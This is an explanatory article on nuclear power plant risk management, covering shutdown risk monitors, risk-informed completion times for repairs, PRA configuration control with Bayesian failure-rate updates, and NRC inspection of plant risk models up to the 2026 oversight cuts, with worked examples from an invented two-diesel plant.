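Once the outage starts, jobs overrun and equipment breaks, so the planned colours may no longer be right. Every day, staff review what happened in the past 24 hours and what they expect in the next 24, and they rerun ORAM if the schedule changes significantly. Screens around the site and a daily newsletter show the colours, so a welder or crane driver can find out which functions have little backup that day. The paper calls the tools effective but doesn't count the risky combinations they prevented, and it was written by employees of Westinghouse, a supplier to the industry.

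In Japan, the COSMOS system covers both running and shut-down reactors. *Risk Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Applications Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Kuramoto, 2014) describes the two main uses of COSMOS as monitoring risk during maintenance at power and evaluating shutdown risk for every outage. A plant with a PRA for both conditions can calculate the risk of a job in each, which helps staff decide whether to do it before or during the outage.

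### What a count leaves out

In a shutdown PRA, analysts divide the outage into periods during which the water level, heat and equipment stay roughly the same. For each period, they estimate how often cooling might fail and how likely the crew would be to restore it in time. They then weight each period's result by its length and add up the results, as with the ICDP.

Suppose that at the invented plant the chance of losing all outside power in a day is 1 in 1,000 with one line in service and 1 in 10,000 with both. The diesels are as reliable as those in the earlier two-diesel example, so the chance that neither runs is 0.0035 if both are available and 0.051 if only one is. If the pumps lose power, the chance that the crew fails to restore it before the water boils is 50 per cent at low water and 2 per cent at high water.

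| Chance that the pumps lose power until the water boils | Original schedule, in a million | After moving the overhaul, in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.001 × 0.051 × 0.5 = 25.5 | 0.001 × 0.0035 × 0.5 = 1.75 |
| Thursday | 0.0001 × 0.051 × 0.02 = 0.1 | 0.0001 × 0.051 × 0.02 = 0.1 |
| Both days | 25.6 | 1.85 |

Moving one job cuts this risk by a factor of almost fourteen, though the tree shows only a change from orange to yellow. The calculation also shows that Thursday is by far the safer day, but a planner who looked only at heat removal would see its colour change from green to yellow. The tree requires less equipment when the water is high, but the colour doesn't show that the crew would have hours to respond.

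Suppose instead that diesel B needed the overhaul and the planners put it on Thursday. The plant would still have three power sources, and both functions would keep the same colours. But cooling pump B is the only one in service that day, and diesel A can't supply it, so the pump would lose power if both outside lines failed. Scheduling the overhaul that day would therefore raise Thursday's figure about twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2 in a million. Analysts can build such links into the trees, but they have to think of them first. Some plants that the NRC visited avoided the problem by working on only one side of the plant at a time.

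Counting backups also treats them all as equally reliable. A tree would have counted Vogtle's remaining diesel as one full power source whether or not its sensor kept failing. A PRA would have assigned the diesel a higher chance of failure, but only if someone had entered the plant's own failure records.

The colour also leaves out the chance of an accident starting, unless the plant adds it separately. If a crane working near the remaining line made a loss of outside power ten times as likely on Wednesday, the chance of boiling under the revised schedule would rise from 1.75 to 17.5 in a million, but the colour would stay yellow. EPRI's *A Survey of Current Shutdown Risk Evaluation Practices at Nuclear Power Plants* (2014) covered the methods used at 40 reactors, 34 of them in the US. Half of the reactors had shutdown models that did not address the events that could start an accident. Many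 plants had separate rules for especially risky work, and some of these rules raised the colour by one level while the work lasted.

The survey also found that plants' reported colours differed widely. Seventeen reactors spent most of their outages in green and 18 in yellow. The difference came partly from design and working practices, and partly from how plants combined the functions into one overall colour. At one plant, the containment function was yellow for most of the outage while most other functions were green, and the analyst reported a mostly green outage. A plant that used the worst colour at each moment would have reported the same outage as mostly yellow. A year later, EPRI (2015) still described gaps in the guidance on judging overall risk when several functions are involved.

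At 29 of the 40 reactors, a single change could turn the result from green or yellow straight to red. This can happen at the invented plant on Thursday, when losing cooling train B would leave no way to remove heat. Planners who treat yellow as a mild warning could miss how little backup remains.

### Why plants still count

Only five of the 40 reactors in the survey used quantified shutdown models. The regulator does not require them, and in 2000 it accepted in its guidance on risk-informed decisions that a qualitative treatment of shutdown could be enough in many cases. A quantified model also takes much more work, because each outage brings different combinations of water level, heat and equipment. In 2018 the US standard for shutdown PRAs was still in a trial period.

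The numbers are also hard to estimate, especially the chance that people will restore cooling in time. In the invented example, this chance is 0.5 at low water, and the whole result rises and falls with it. When the NRC analysed past shutdown events, it had very little information about recovery over the 6 to 24 hours that often mattered. A threefold change in its assumptions strongly affected the two results it tested. The staff concluded that, without a better understanding of how operators respond, nobody could reliably compare the importance of shutdown events with that of events at power.

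Trees avoid this uncertainty by counting how many working backups remain, which planners can check by walking around the plant. EPRI notes that trees are generally considered more cautious than a realistic PRA because they ignore how unlikely a failure may be and tend to weight every function equally. All five reactors with quantified models reported mostly green outages, which fits that view, but the survey did not cover where those plants set their colour thresholds.

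## Can a live risk calculation replace fixed time limits on repairs?

In the US, a plant with the NRC's approval can use a live risk calculation to extend many of its fixed time limits on repairs, but the fixed limits remain in its licence. Plant staff calculate how long the reactor may keep running with a piece of safety equipment out of service, up to 30 days. Engineers call the result a risk-informed completion time (RICT).

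### Two complaints about fixed limits

A completion time is how long the technical specifications allow for restoring a piece of safety equipment. An operator who misses the deadline must normally shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template that agency staff fill in when approving a RICT programme, includes an example with a seven-day limit. An operator who exceeds it has 6 hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to bring it to cold shutdown.

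One complaint about these limits is that they treat each component alone. Suppose the two-diesel plant's specifications allow three days to repair either diesel. In ordinary weather, three days without diesel A give an ICDP (the added probability of core damage) of 1.2 in a million. If the storm from the earlier example lasted all three days, the ICDP would be 12.5 in a million, but the limit would still be three days.

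The other complaint is that a fixed limit can force a shutdown that carries its own risk. Shutting down disturbs a steadily running plant, and the pumps that then cool the fuel need electric power, which the missing diesel is supposed to back up. Suppose a forced shutdown of the two-diesel plant adds 2 in a million to the chance of core damage, while each extra day at power without diesel A adds about 0.4 in a million. Finishing the repair at power is then safer unless it needs more than about five more days.

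A plant that needs more time can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, as it could before RICT programmes. Weglian describes this as a one-time request to stay at power beyond the limit, based on a detailed risk assessment of every configuration planned for the extra period. An operator with an approved RICT programme can extend the limit without asking the NRC first.

### The South Texas pilot

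The NRC has accepted PRA as part of the case for changing technical specifications since the mid-1980s, according to its web page *Risk Management Technical Specifications*. Such a change could replace one fixed limit with another. The two-reactor South Texas Project applied for several changes in May 1995, and the NRC extended the time allowed for repairs to 14 days for a standby diesel and seven days for a loop of the essential cooling-water or chilled-water system. In return, the plant had to describe in its specifications the programme that staff would use to assess the risk of each configuration.

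In August 2004 the plant's operating company, STPNOC, asked to calculate the time limits on repairs instead of using fixed ones. Its *Description of Changes and Safety Evaluation* proposed a "risk-informed process" for systems including the steam-line isolation valves, the feedwater and cooling-water systems, and the electric power supplies. The NRC agreed and issued "broad scope" amendments for both reactors in its letter *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2*.

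The pilot's clearest result was therefore legal, establishing that a US reactor could have a licence under which staff calculate many of the repair limits. The application and approval came before the reactors operated under the new rule, so neither shows how often staff extended a repair or how much risk the extensions added.

Meanwhile, the industry was preparing a version for other plants. EPRI published *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* in 2004, and the Nuclear Energy Institute issued its own guide, NEI 06-09, in November 2006. A subcommittee of the ACRS, the NRC's committee of outside advisers, reviewed the NEI guide in March 2007, and the NRC accepted it with conditions two months later.

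The reactor owners' joint Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) turned the guide into standard licence text, known as TSTF-505. The NRC announced in March 2012 that plants could use the first revision, but in November 2016 it suspended its approval because staff had found problems while reviewing individual plants' applications. A second revision followed in July 2018. The NRC approved further changes to the programme in December 2023, and TSTF (2024) corrected an error in the licence text three months later.

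### How the limit moves during a repair

If diesel A fails at the two-diesel plant, the three-day limit still starts. Plant staff can also calculate a RICT, the time from the start of the outage until the ICDP reaches 10 in a million (10⁻⁵). Losing diesel A raises the CDF by 142.5 per million reactor-years, so the RICT is about 25.6 days. The 10⁻⁵ limit comes from the guide NEI 06-09 and matches the top band used under the Maintenance Rule. The NRC accepted the limit when it approved the guide.

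A parallel limit of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) applies to large early releases, and the plant must use whichever limit it would reach first. If one in five of the extra core damage accidents led to such a release, the plant would reach the release limit after 12.8 days.

The plant must start risk management actions, such as protecting diesel B, when the ICDP reaches 1 in a million. With diesel A out of service, it reaches that threshold in about 2.6 days. NRC reviewers questioned this arrangement in a draft of the guide, because a plant with a 30-day limit could wait 72 hours before doing anything. Under the approved guide, if planners expect a job to pass the threshold, staff must begin the actions at the earliest appropriate time. After an unexpected failure, the plant can still wait until the ICDP reaches the threshold, unless staff expect a long repair and choose to act sooner.

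Some equipment affects the calculated risk so little that its RICT would be very long. An outage that raised the CDF by 20 per million would take six months to reach the limit. The programme therefore sets a "backstop" of 30 days. If the operator has not restored the equipment by then, it must begin shutting down, even if the calculated RICT is longer.

Staff must recalculate the RICT when the plant's configuration changes. They must do this before a planned change and within 12 hours of a failure, or sooner if the technical specifications set a shorter completion time. They don't have to recalculate after a change that lowers the risk, though they will usually want to, because the new limit would be later.

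Suppose a pump in another system fails on day 4 while diesel A is still out. With both out, the CDF is 800 per million per year above the baseline. The first four days used 1.6 in a million of the allowance, and at the higher rate the remaining 8.4 will last only 3.9 days. The limit therefore falls from 25.6 days to about 7.9 days after the start of the outage. If the crew repairs the pump on day 6, the limit rises to 16.4 days, but not back to 25.6, because the two days with both out used up part of the allowance.

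| Days since diesel A failed | Event | ICDP so far, in a million | Limit, in days from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diesel A fails | 0 | 25.6 |
| 2.6 | Plant must start risk management actions | 1.0 | 25.6 |
| 3 | Fixed limit passes | 1.2 | 25.6 |
| 4 | Pump fails | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 6 | Crew repairs pump | 5.9 | 16.4 |

If the limit passes before the crew restores diesel A, or a new calculation shows that it has already passed, the operator must begin shutting down. When another failure occurs late in the repair, the new limit can pass before the staff have calculated it. For example, if the pump failed on day 24, the plant would have only about seven hours left, but the staff would have up to 12 hours to calculate the new limit. The extra five hours would add a risk of about 0.5 in a million. This overrun is small, but a careful crew would start calculating at once.

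Separate checks cover the accumulated risk. Under NEI 06-09, a plant must periodically show that its extensions add less than 10 per million reactor-years to the CDF, and that its total CDF is below 100 per million. The limits for the LERF are a tenth of these. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September, has inspectors check that the plant adds up this risk over 52 weeks. If the two-diesel plant used the full 25.6 days once, the time after day 3 would add 8.8 in a million, nearly 90 per cent of the year's allowance.

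### What the programme does not allow

A plant with a RICT programme may not voluntarily enter a configuration with a CDF above 1,000 per million reactor-years (10⁻³ a year). The NRC declined to endorse this figure as a ceiling under the Maintenance Rule, but it is a ceiling for plants that extend their completion times. Under this limit, the two-diesel plant in the earlier example could not choose to take diesel A out during the storm, because its CDF would be 1,540 per million.

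The most important restriction applies when a system loses its function entirely. Under the NRC's template, a plant can extend the repair time for one failed train of a two-train system, but not for both. If both diesels failed at the same moment, the CDF would rise to 3,010 per million, and the formula alone would allow the two-diesel plant to run for another 29 hours. The restriction instead requires the operator to follow the original specifications, which normally means shutting down. However, the NRC's inspection procedure does allow for plants whose own licences permit an extension after a loss of function under additional constraints.

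Whether a failure counts as a loss of function depends on which equipment the plant's accident analyses rely on. A plant can apply for permission to use a RICT for periods when both of its outside power lines are inoperable, because those analyses assume that the diesel generators will supply the safety equipment. The NRC then checks that the diesels can supply it and reviews the other available power sources.

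The calculation applies only in operating modes that the PRA supports, usually when the reactor is running or starting up. The PRA must cover fires and floods inside the plant as well as equipment failures, and the plant must account for earthquakes and other significant outside hazards. Analysts need the NRC's approval before using a method it has not already accepted.

Because of these restrictions, the programme addresses only part of each complaint about fixed limits. It accounts for combinations of failures when operators want more time, but it doesn't shorten the original limit when a combination is unusually dangerous. In a long storm, the calculation for diesel A would give only 2.4 days, but the technical specifications would still allow three. Operators might act sooner because of the Maintenance Rule, but the RICT programme would not require a shutdown.

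The calculation also measures only the risk added at power, and the RICT expires when that risk reaches a fixed amount. It does not compare the risk of continuing to run with the risk of shutting down. At the two-diesel plant, a crew that needed one more day when the RICT expired would have to begin a shutdown that carried five times the risk of finishing the repair.

### How many plants have adopted it

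*Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations* (Zoulis, 2022) reports that early in 2022 only 27 of the 93 US reactors had approval for either a RICT programme or a separate programme that grades equipment by its importance to safety, so at most 27 had a RICT programme.

Adoption has since grown quickly. By the end of September 2025, the NRC had approved 65 of 71 applications, counted by reactor, and was reviewing the other six, according to its *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The previous report showed 62 approvals out of the same 71 applications at the end of March. About seven in ten US reactors can therefore now use the method.

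The figures count approvals, not extensions, so they don't show whether plants use a RICT every month or once in several years. The plants should have this data, because they must record the risk of every extension for the 52-week total. An owner could value the programme as insurance against a forced shutdown, even if its staff rarely needed it.

### When an error in the model changes a legal limit

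Under the Maintenance Rule, a plant that underestimates its risk may take too few precautions, but its technical specifications still set a fixed limit on repair time. Under a RICT programme, the same mistake also gives the plant more time to finish the repair before the reactor has to shut down.

The NRC's template states that most uncertainties have relatively little effect on the risk of a longer completion time, because they tend to affect the risk figures with and without the equipment similarly. This is true of some errors. For example, overestimating the unrelated accident sequences at the two-diesel plant doesn't change the incremental CDF, so the limit would still be 25.6 days.

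The argument is much weaker for errors about the backup equipment. Suppose each diesel's chance of failing is really 0.10, but the model still uses 0.05. The correct increase in CDF would be 270 per million, which gives a limit of 13.5 days. A plant that stayed at power for the full 25.6 days would comply with its calculated limit but take almost twice the intended risk. With the fixed three-day limit, the same error would matter far less, because the true ICDP would be only 2.2 in a million.

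The 30-day backstop limits the harm from such errors. The NRC also reviews the PRA before approving the programme, and the plant must keep the model up to date and correct errors that significantly affect the limits. Under the NRC's 2026 inspection procedure, inspectors should also check individual extensions and confirm that the calculation uses a zero-maintenance model. If only the two-diesel plant's baseline figure included average maintenance, diesel A's limit would be about a day too long.

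The NRC also suggests walking through the plant to check that equipment the model treats as available really is. Inspectors should give priority to RICTs that use new PRA methods or changed assumptions, and may skip those whose calculated risk is more than a factor of ten below the thresholds. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a large calculated margin is less reassuring if the model itself is wrong. The NRC grades failures in a RICT programme with the same method it uses for poor maintenance assessments.

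Even if the risk model were perfect, the programme would let a plant spend longer with one of two trains out of service, when a single further failure can disable the whole function. The NRC acknowledges that this weakens defence in depth, the principle of relying on several independent layers of protection. It considers this acceptable because the remaining train can still do the job, the calculation includes the extra time without a backup, and the plant must take risk management actions. Someone who gives more weight to backups than to calculated probabilities could reasonably prefer the shorter limit.

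### Unexplained faults

Because an unexplained failure of diesel A also casts doubt on diesel B, a RICT based on planned maintenance would be too generous.

Under the standard licence text, staff must act if the fixed limit passes before they have finished investigating whether other equipment is affected. They must either include the greater chance of a common-cause failure in the calculation or take extra risk management actions that the calculation doesn't already include. The extra actions must support the equipment that can still perform the function and, if practicable, reduce the chance that an accident requiring that function will start.

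The choice affects how long the two-diesel plant can run. With the figures used earlier, an unexplained failure of diesel A raises the CDF to 216 per million, which gives a limit of 18.7 days. If the staff instead post a guard at diesel B and postpone work in the switchyard, they can keep the limit of 25.6 days. The programme treats the two responses as equivalent, although nobody has to show that the precautions reduce risk enough to justify the extra week.

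The calculation doesn't settle the question either, because the common-cause figure is uncertain. If the true chance that diesel B has also failed were 1 in 10 instead of the 1 in 51 used here, the limit would be about nine days. The most useful response is therefore to find the cause quickly, but a later deadline makes that less urgent.

### "Inoperable" in law, "functional" in the model

Equipment can fail to meet the technical specifications and still be able to prevent an accident. Suppose diesel A must reach full speed within 10 seconds but now takes 12, and the PRA shows that 30 seconds would be soon enough. The diesel is legally inoperable, so the completion time starts to run. But the plant may be able to treat it as functional in the RICT calculation.

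The case for allowing this is that a risk-based limit should reflect what the equipment can actually do. A slow diesel is much better than one in pieces, and a calculation that treated them alike would overstate the risk. Diesel B also still meets the full requirements, so the specified safety function doesn't depend on the faulty diesel.

A single judgement can wrongly remove most of the calculated risk. If staff treat diesel A as fully functional, the calculated CDF doesn't rise, and only the 30-day backstop limits the repair time. If the slow start is in fact the first sign of a fault that would stop the diesel in an emergency, the plant will have taken an ICDP of 11.7 in a million over those 30 days while recording none. The NRC therefore tells inspectors to check that the plant has documented "credible and technically defensible" reasons for calling the equipment functional. Inspectors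 can review the judgement, but the plant can act on it before they do.

### Heysham 2 and Torness

In Britain, staff at Heysham 2 and at Torness, a similar station in Scotland, use the ESOP risk monitor to help them comply with their operating limits. When equipment fails, the software shows operators which plant conditions and limits now apply. It also gives planners and operators risk information for their decisions. Its main purpose therefore differs from that of a RICT programme, in which the risk calculation sets the repair deadline.

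The British stations have also used ESOP results to justify more time, so the difference is not absolute. In August 2022, an ONR inspector at Heysham 2 sampled assessments that used the results to extend "urgent maintenance" into "normal maintenance". At Torness, which ONR inspected that November, the records included cases where staff had used ESOP results to extend the time allowed for required actions. Each station's Nuclear Safety Group made the assessments, so specialists considered the result before the station relied on it.

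ONR's *Torness* gives the station a green rating, the same as Heysham 2. The inspector found that control-room operators, work planners and safety staff were experienced and confident in using ESOP, and that the station's arrangements for it were adequate. But ESOP had known faults, some of which had kept the station from using its most up-to-date PRA for decisions. The station also needed to make sure it had enough qualified people to support the software until the reactors closed.

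ONR judged ESOP adequate for the time being but considered it essential to fix these problems promptly. It expected the station to rely on the monitor more as the plant aged, because older equipment fails more often and needs more maintenance. The owner, EDF, had started a project to upgrade the software at both stations. Until the upgrade was finished, staff at Torness were managing their operating limits, and sometimes extending them, with a monitor that did not use the newer model of the plant.

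## What keeps the model true to the plant?

Every plant's risk model lags behind the plant to some extent, as it did at Torness, because shift crews enter configuration changes within hours but analysts revise the PRA only every few years. Until the analysts finish the next revision, the plant bases its decisions on the approved version, called the model of record.

US engineers use the term "PRA configuration control" for keeping the model matched to the plant. The American standard for PRAs, in a passage that the NRC quotes to its inspectors, requires the model to match the plant to a degree "sufficient to support the applications for which it is being used". It sets no single degree of accuracy for all PRAs.

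### How a change in the plant reaches the model

Suppose the two-diesel plant rewrites its procedure for restoring power after both diesels fail. The new version adds a check that slows the crew, and the chance that they fail to restore power in time rises from 0.1 to 0.2. No equipment has gone out of service, so the shift crew has nothing to enter in the risk monitor, and the monitor will keep using 0.1 until somebody tells the PRA team about the change.

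Once the team knows about a change, an analyst screens it to decide whether it affects anything in the model. Relevant changes include a new way for a pump to fail, or a difference in how much equipment is enough to do a job or how long operators have to act, but not a new coat of paint. If the change matters, the analyst records it in a change log for the next scheduled update. The team may add it to a working model in the meantime to see what difference it makes. At the update, analysts incorporate the logged changes, solve the PRA again, document the result and get it approved as the new model of record. They also need to review the log as a whole between updates, because several minor changes can matter in combination.

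A delay in updating the model can do more harm than one would expect from the yearly risk figure. At the two-diesel plant, the slower procedure raises the baseline CDF from 20.5 to 31 per million reactor-years, which an analyst might reasonably call modest. But it doubles the increase in CDF from losing diesel A, from 142.5 to 285 per million. This cuts the risk-informed completion time from 25.6 days to 12.8. If the change stayed in the log, the plant would allow twice as long for the repair as it should.

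The industry guide for RICT programmes requires plants to update the PRA at least once every two refuelling cycles, and to correct any error that significantly affects the calculated time limits as soon as practicable. Most US reactors refuel every 18 or 24 months, so the longest allowed gap between updates is three or four years, close to what most participants at the 2013 Stockholm workshop wanted. The federal regulation on grading equipment by its importance to safety has the same two-cycle limit. Plants take on these duties when they adopt programmes that rely on the PRA, so the exact wording depends on the programme.

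### Maintenance, upgrades and peer review

Analysts have to classify each revision of the PRA as maintenance or an upgrade. Maintenance keeps the existing model current, for example by adding a new valve or changing a failure rate to reflect recent tests. An upgrade brings in a new method, or changes the model's scope or capability enough to affect the important accident sequences. Changing the two-diesel plant's recovery figure from 0.1 to 0.2 with the same method would be maintenance, while replacing the method for estimating all human errors would normally be an upgrade.

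The classification matters because an upgrade needs a peer review, in which PRA specialists from outside the plant's team check the new work against the national standard. In its first guidance on PRA quality, the NRC accepted a peer review as an alternative to the standard. It now expects the review to confirm that the PRA meets the standard. The reviewers mostly come from other plant owners and consulting firms, so they know the work well but belong to the same industry.

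Peer reviewers assess the model as it stands at the time of the review. They can judge whether the analysts used a sound method for the diesel generators, but they can't account for a pipe that the plant reroutes two years later. Routine maintenance of the model has to capture that change, and it doesn't require outside review. An upgrade does, so an owner could avoid the cost of a review by classifying an upgrade as maintenance. This is one reason inspectors now check the classification.

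### Learning from failures

Even if nobody alters the plant, its failure records keep growing. A single plant rarely has enough failures of one kind to give a reliable rate, so analysts start from industry-wide data and adjust the estimate using the plant's own records. They do this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising an estimate given new evidence.

Suppose the industry's experience with a type of cooling pump is equivalent to 2 failures in 200,000 hours of running. Analysts represent this starting estimate, called the prior, as a gamma distribution, a curve showing how plausible each failure rate λ is. The curve is proportional to λ × e^(−200,000λ), and its mean is 2/200,000, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour.

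The plant's own pumps have failed 3 times in 100,000 hours. If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, the probability of that record is proportional to λ³ × e^(−100,000λ). Multiplying the two expressions gives λ⁴ × e^(−300,000λ), which is another gamma distribution, equivalent to 5 failures in 300,000 hours. The analyst can therefore just add the failures and add the hours.

| | Failures | Hours | Mean rate per hour | Range with 90 per cent probability |
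|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry prior | 2 | 200,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plant's own record | 3 | 100,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | |
| Combined | 5 | 300,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The combined estimate lies between the other two, and closer to the industry's because the prior represents twice as many hours as the plant's data. The analyst has to judge how much weight to give the prior. If the analyst had treated the same industry rate as 20 failures in 2 million hours, the plant's three failures would have raised the estimate only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A heavy prior keeps a few chance failures from raising the estimate too much, but it also delays the response to pumps that really are worse than average.

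The method assumes a constant failure rate, so its estimate is slow to reflect ageing. It gives the same result wherever in the record the three failures fall. If all three came in the last 20,000 hours, which is the last fifth of the record, the recent rate would be 15 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nine times the combined estimate. The probability of that happening by chance, if the rate were constant, is less than one in a hundred.

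A clean record provides very little evidence about how often rare events occur. A fault that occurs on average once in ten million hours has a 99 per cent chance of not occurring in 100,000 hours. If it were ten times as common, the chance would still be 90 per cent. This is why a plant's estimates for common-cause failures stay close to the industry's figures however carefully its analysts update them.

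Old data can also describe conditions that no longer exist. If the plant switches a pump to a cheaper lubricant or starts running a standby pump continuously, the hours recorded before the change no longer represent how the pump operates. Combining them with the new hours makes any early sign of trouble harder to see. No formula determines how much of the old record still applies, so someone has to judge.

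### Nobody was checking afterwards

The NRC reviews a plant's PRA before approving a programme that depends on it, such as one for calculating repair deadlines. After that approval and any inspection of how the plant implemented the programme, the agency had no routine inspection to confirm that the PRA still matched the plant. It formed a working group in January 2021 to close this gap.

*Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations* (Zoulis, 2023) describes visits by teams of four NRC specialists to eight plants whose owners had volunteered. Each visit generally lasted a week. The visits were not inspections, and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped to arrange them. All eight plants used their PRAs to set the intervals between equipment tests, and five had RICT programmes. The teams concentrated on how each plant handled changes, to avoid repeating the peer reviewers'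 work.

The teams judged that the plants kept their models well enough to support the programmes, and that the written procedures at all eight met the intent of the national standard. Most plants had a clear process for engineering changes, with a checklist that brought in the PRA staff. Most had no such process for news from operations, maintenance and the rest of the industry. Analysts learned of it through their experience, their contacts and meetings of plant owners' groups, an arrangement that fails when the analyst with the contacts retires. The teams also found that some decisions to leave things out of the model had no adequate written reason.

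At one two-reactor site, the owner installed two extra diesel generators. An automatic controller would connect them to the safety equipment only if both were running. To use one alone, operators had to override the controller and take further steps. The PRA assumed that either generator was enough, but left out the chance that operators would fail to override the controller. With invented figures, if each generator fails 5 per cent of the time and operators fail at the override one time in ten, the chance of getting no power from either generator is 1.2 per cent. A model that leaves out operator failure gives 0.25 per cent.

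The same site's failure records were also inconsistent. For its main emergency diesels, the PRA notebook counted two failures over a period in which the plant had documented six under the Maintenance Rule. Some of the other four may not have met the PRA's definition of a failure, which differs from the Maintenance Rule's, but the plant had not recorded why it excluded them. Such exclusions can substantially change the estimated failure rate. If an analyst left out two of the three pump failures in the earlier example, the combined record would be 3 failures in 300,000 hours, exactly the industry rate, and the update would not show that the plant's pumps were worse than average.

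Another plant had replaced a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, with an identical one. Its procedures did not require a PRA review of like-for-like replacements, which is sensible for the replacement itself. But the NRC team found that the model had never included the valve's failure to close, which could send cooling water the wrong way. The plant had no written justification for the omission either.

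A third plant had last updated its failure data in 2016. Its staff explained that they had been busy setting up the RICT and equipment-grading programmes, which depended on the PRA, and that new data rarely changed the results much. The plant had also found that a type of electrical fault would have little effect on its CDF, but it had not checked the effect on its calculated repair deadlines. As the example of the slower procedure shows, these deadlines can change a lot even when the CDF changes little.

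The owners entered these potential problems in their corrective action programmes, which plants use to record and fix faults. Zoulis does not estimate how much any of them changed the calculated risk, so they are better evidence of weak record-keeping than of dangerous models. Eight volunteers are also a small sample, and their PRAs were probably better than most, since an owner who knew that its PRA was poor would have had little reason to invite the regulator in.

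### What inspectors look for now

The NRC first turned these lessons into optional advice for inspectors in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control* (2024). In 2026 it moved the advice into Inspection Procedure 71111.13, which inspectors already used to check maintenance risk assessments. An objective of the edition in force since 1 September 2026 is to verify that those assessments are based on a PRA that reflects the actual plant.

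Inspectors can test this by following a single change. They choose a modification that matters to risk and look for it in the change log. If the plant made the modification long enough ago, they check that it has reached the model of record. They can do the same with emergency procedures, especially where operators have limited time to act. The NRC also suggests checking how old the failure data are, whether the plant has a backlog of unresolved issues, and whether each upgrade has had its peer review. Inspectors should give priority to updates that nobody from the agency has examined. Senior reactor analysts, the risk specialists in the regional offices, help inspectors choose samples. Inspectors tell them about any concern that may need evaluation, even a minor one.

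It is less clear how much of this inspectors must do. Under the edition the NRC put into effect on 1 July 2026, two of each year's samples at most sites "should include a deeper review" of PRA configuration control. Two months later the NRC replaced that with a recommendation to review the programme for selected samples "as necessary", particularly after changes to equipment or procedures. Inspectors still complete at least 12 samples a year at a two-reactor site under the procedure as a whole, with a budget of 75 to 125 hours.

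The softer wording has some merit, because a fixed quota could send inspectors to a model that has hardly changed since its last review when their time would be better spent at a plant that has just rebuilt its electrical system. But the working group set out to fix the lack of any routine follow-up, and an inspector who is short of time can now reasonably decide that no sample in a given year needs the deeper review. If a plant fails to report its changes to its own PRA team, inspectors may also have few reasons to look.

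The guidance also concentrates on whether the plant has a sound process and follows it. Inspectors don't rebuild the PRA. If an analyst records a change promptly and documents it well but misjudges its effect, the paperwork will still look good.

### The regulator's own models

The NRC keeps its own PRA of each operating US plant, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, which it can use to check the plant's numbers. Idaho National Laboratory develops and maintains these models for the agency, using a common structure and largely common data so that results from different plants are easier to compare. NRC analysts use them to grade inspection findings and to estimate how close an actual event came to core damage. Inspectors reviewing a RICT can use the plant's SPAR model, with an analyst's help, to see which of the remaining equipment matters most.

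Suppose the NRC's SPAR model of the two-diesel plant gives nearly twice the plant's own figure for the risk added by losing diesel A. The difference gives the analysts a reason to compare the two models, though it doesn't show which is wrong. They find that the NRC assumes a higher chance of failure for each diesel. If the plant can support its lower figure with recent tests, the NRC's model needs correcting, but if the plant's last data are from 2016, the plant needs to justify its figure.

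SPAR models are usually simpler than the plants' own PRAs, and their value as an independent check is limited because the NRC depends on owners for much of the information about how each plant is built and run. If an owner never reported the override needed to run one extra generator, both models could leave it out and give nearly the same wrong answer. The NRC also has its own configuration control problem, since its models need updating when a plant changes. Comparing the two models is best at revealing differences in data and assumptions, but somebody has to look at the plant to find something missing from both.

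### Fewer hours at the plants

While the NRC was adding this check, it was preparing to inspect less. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and Executive Order 14300 required it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. NRC staff drafted a plan over the rest of that year, and King (2026) sent it to the Commission on 6 February in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. The plan would cut the hours that inspectors spend directly on routine inspections at a typical site by 38 per cent, from a yearly average of 2,018 to 1,245. Within that total, the hours spent on reactor safety would fall by 30 per cent, from 1,145 to 797.

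The Commission approved the plan on 25 March 2026, with changes. The staff had wanted to drop the separate team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems. The Commission kept it, but with a smaller team and only every three years. The staff had also proposed a 175-hour engineering team inspection every year, which the Commission changed to every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). That averages about 58 hours a year at each site, down from 280 under the previous engineering inspections.

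The plan kept the procedure that contains the PRA check, and King proposed slightly more time for it, although the extra hours were meant to cover work from another procedure that the plan abolished. The 2024 guidance had named nine inspection procedures that could use or support a review of the PRA, but the plan merged five of them, including those for plant modifications and the large engineering inspections, into other procedures. Inspectors who examine a modification closely are well placed to ask whether the PRA includes it, and they will have fewer chances to ask if they do fewer of these examinations.

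Problems with the model may also become harder to see from outside. Under the new criteria, inspectors generally record a fault in the safety systems as a finding only if it actually affects how those systems perform. An outdated failure rate in the model does not make a pump inoperable, so many PRA errors would probably count as minor and stay out of the public reports. Owners must still correct even minor violations.

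The case for the cuts rests mainly on how well the plants have been running. King reports that the yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that made core damage noticeably more likely) fell by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the first five years of the present inspection system. The staff also found procedures that overlapped or took many hours to produce few findings. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* argues that such a record justifies less regulation, and says that two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the changes would let the NRC and industry "focus on what matters most today".

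Commissioner David Wright agreed. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, he praised the staff's "sharper focus on risk-significant activities" and supported holding the engineering inspection only every three years.

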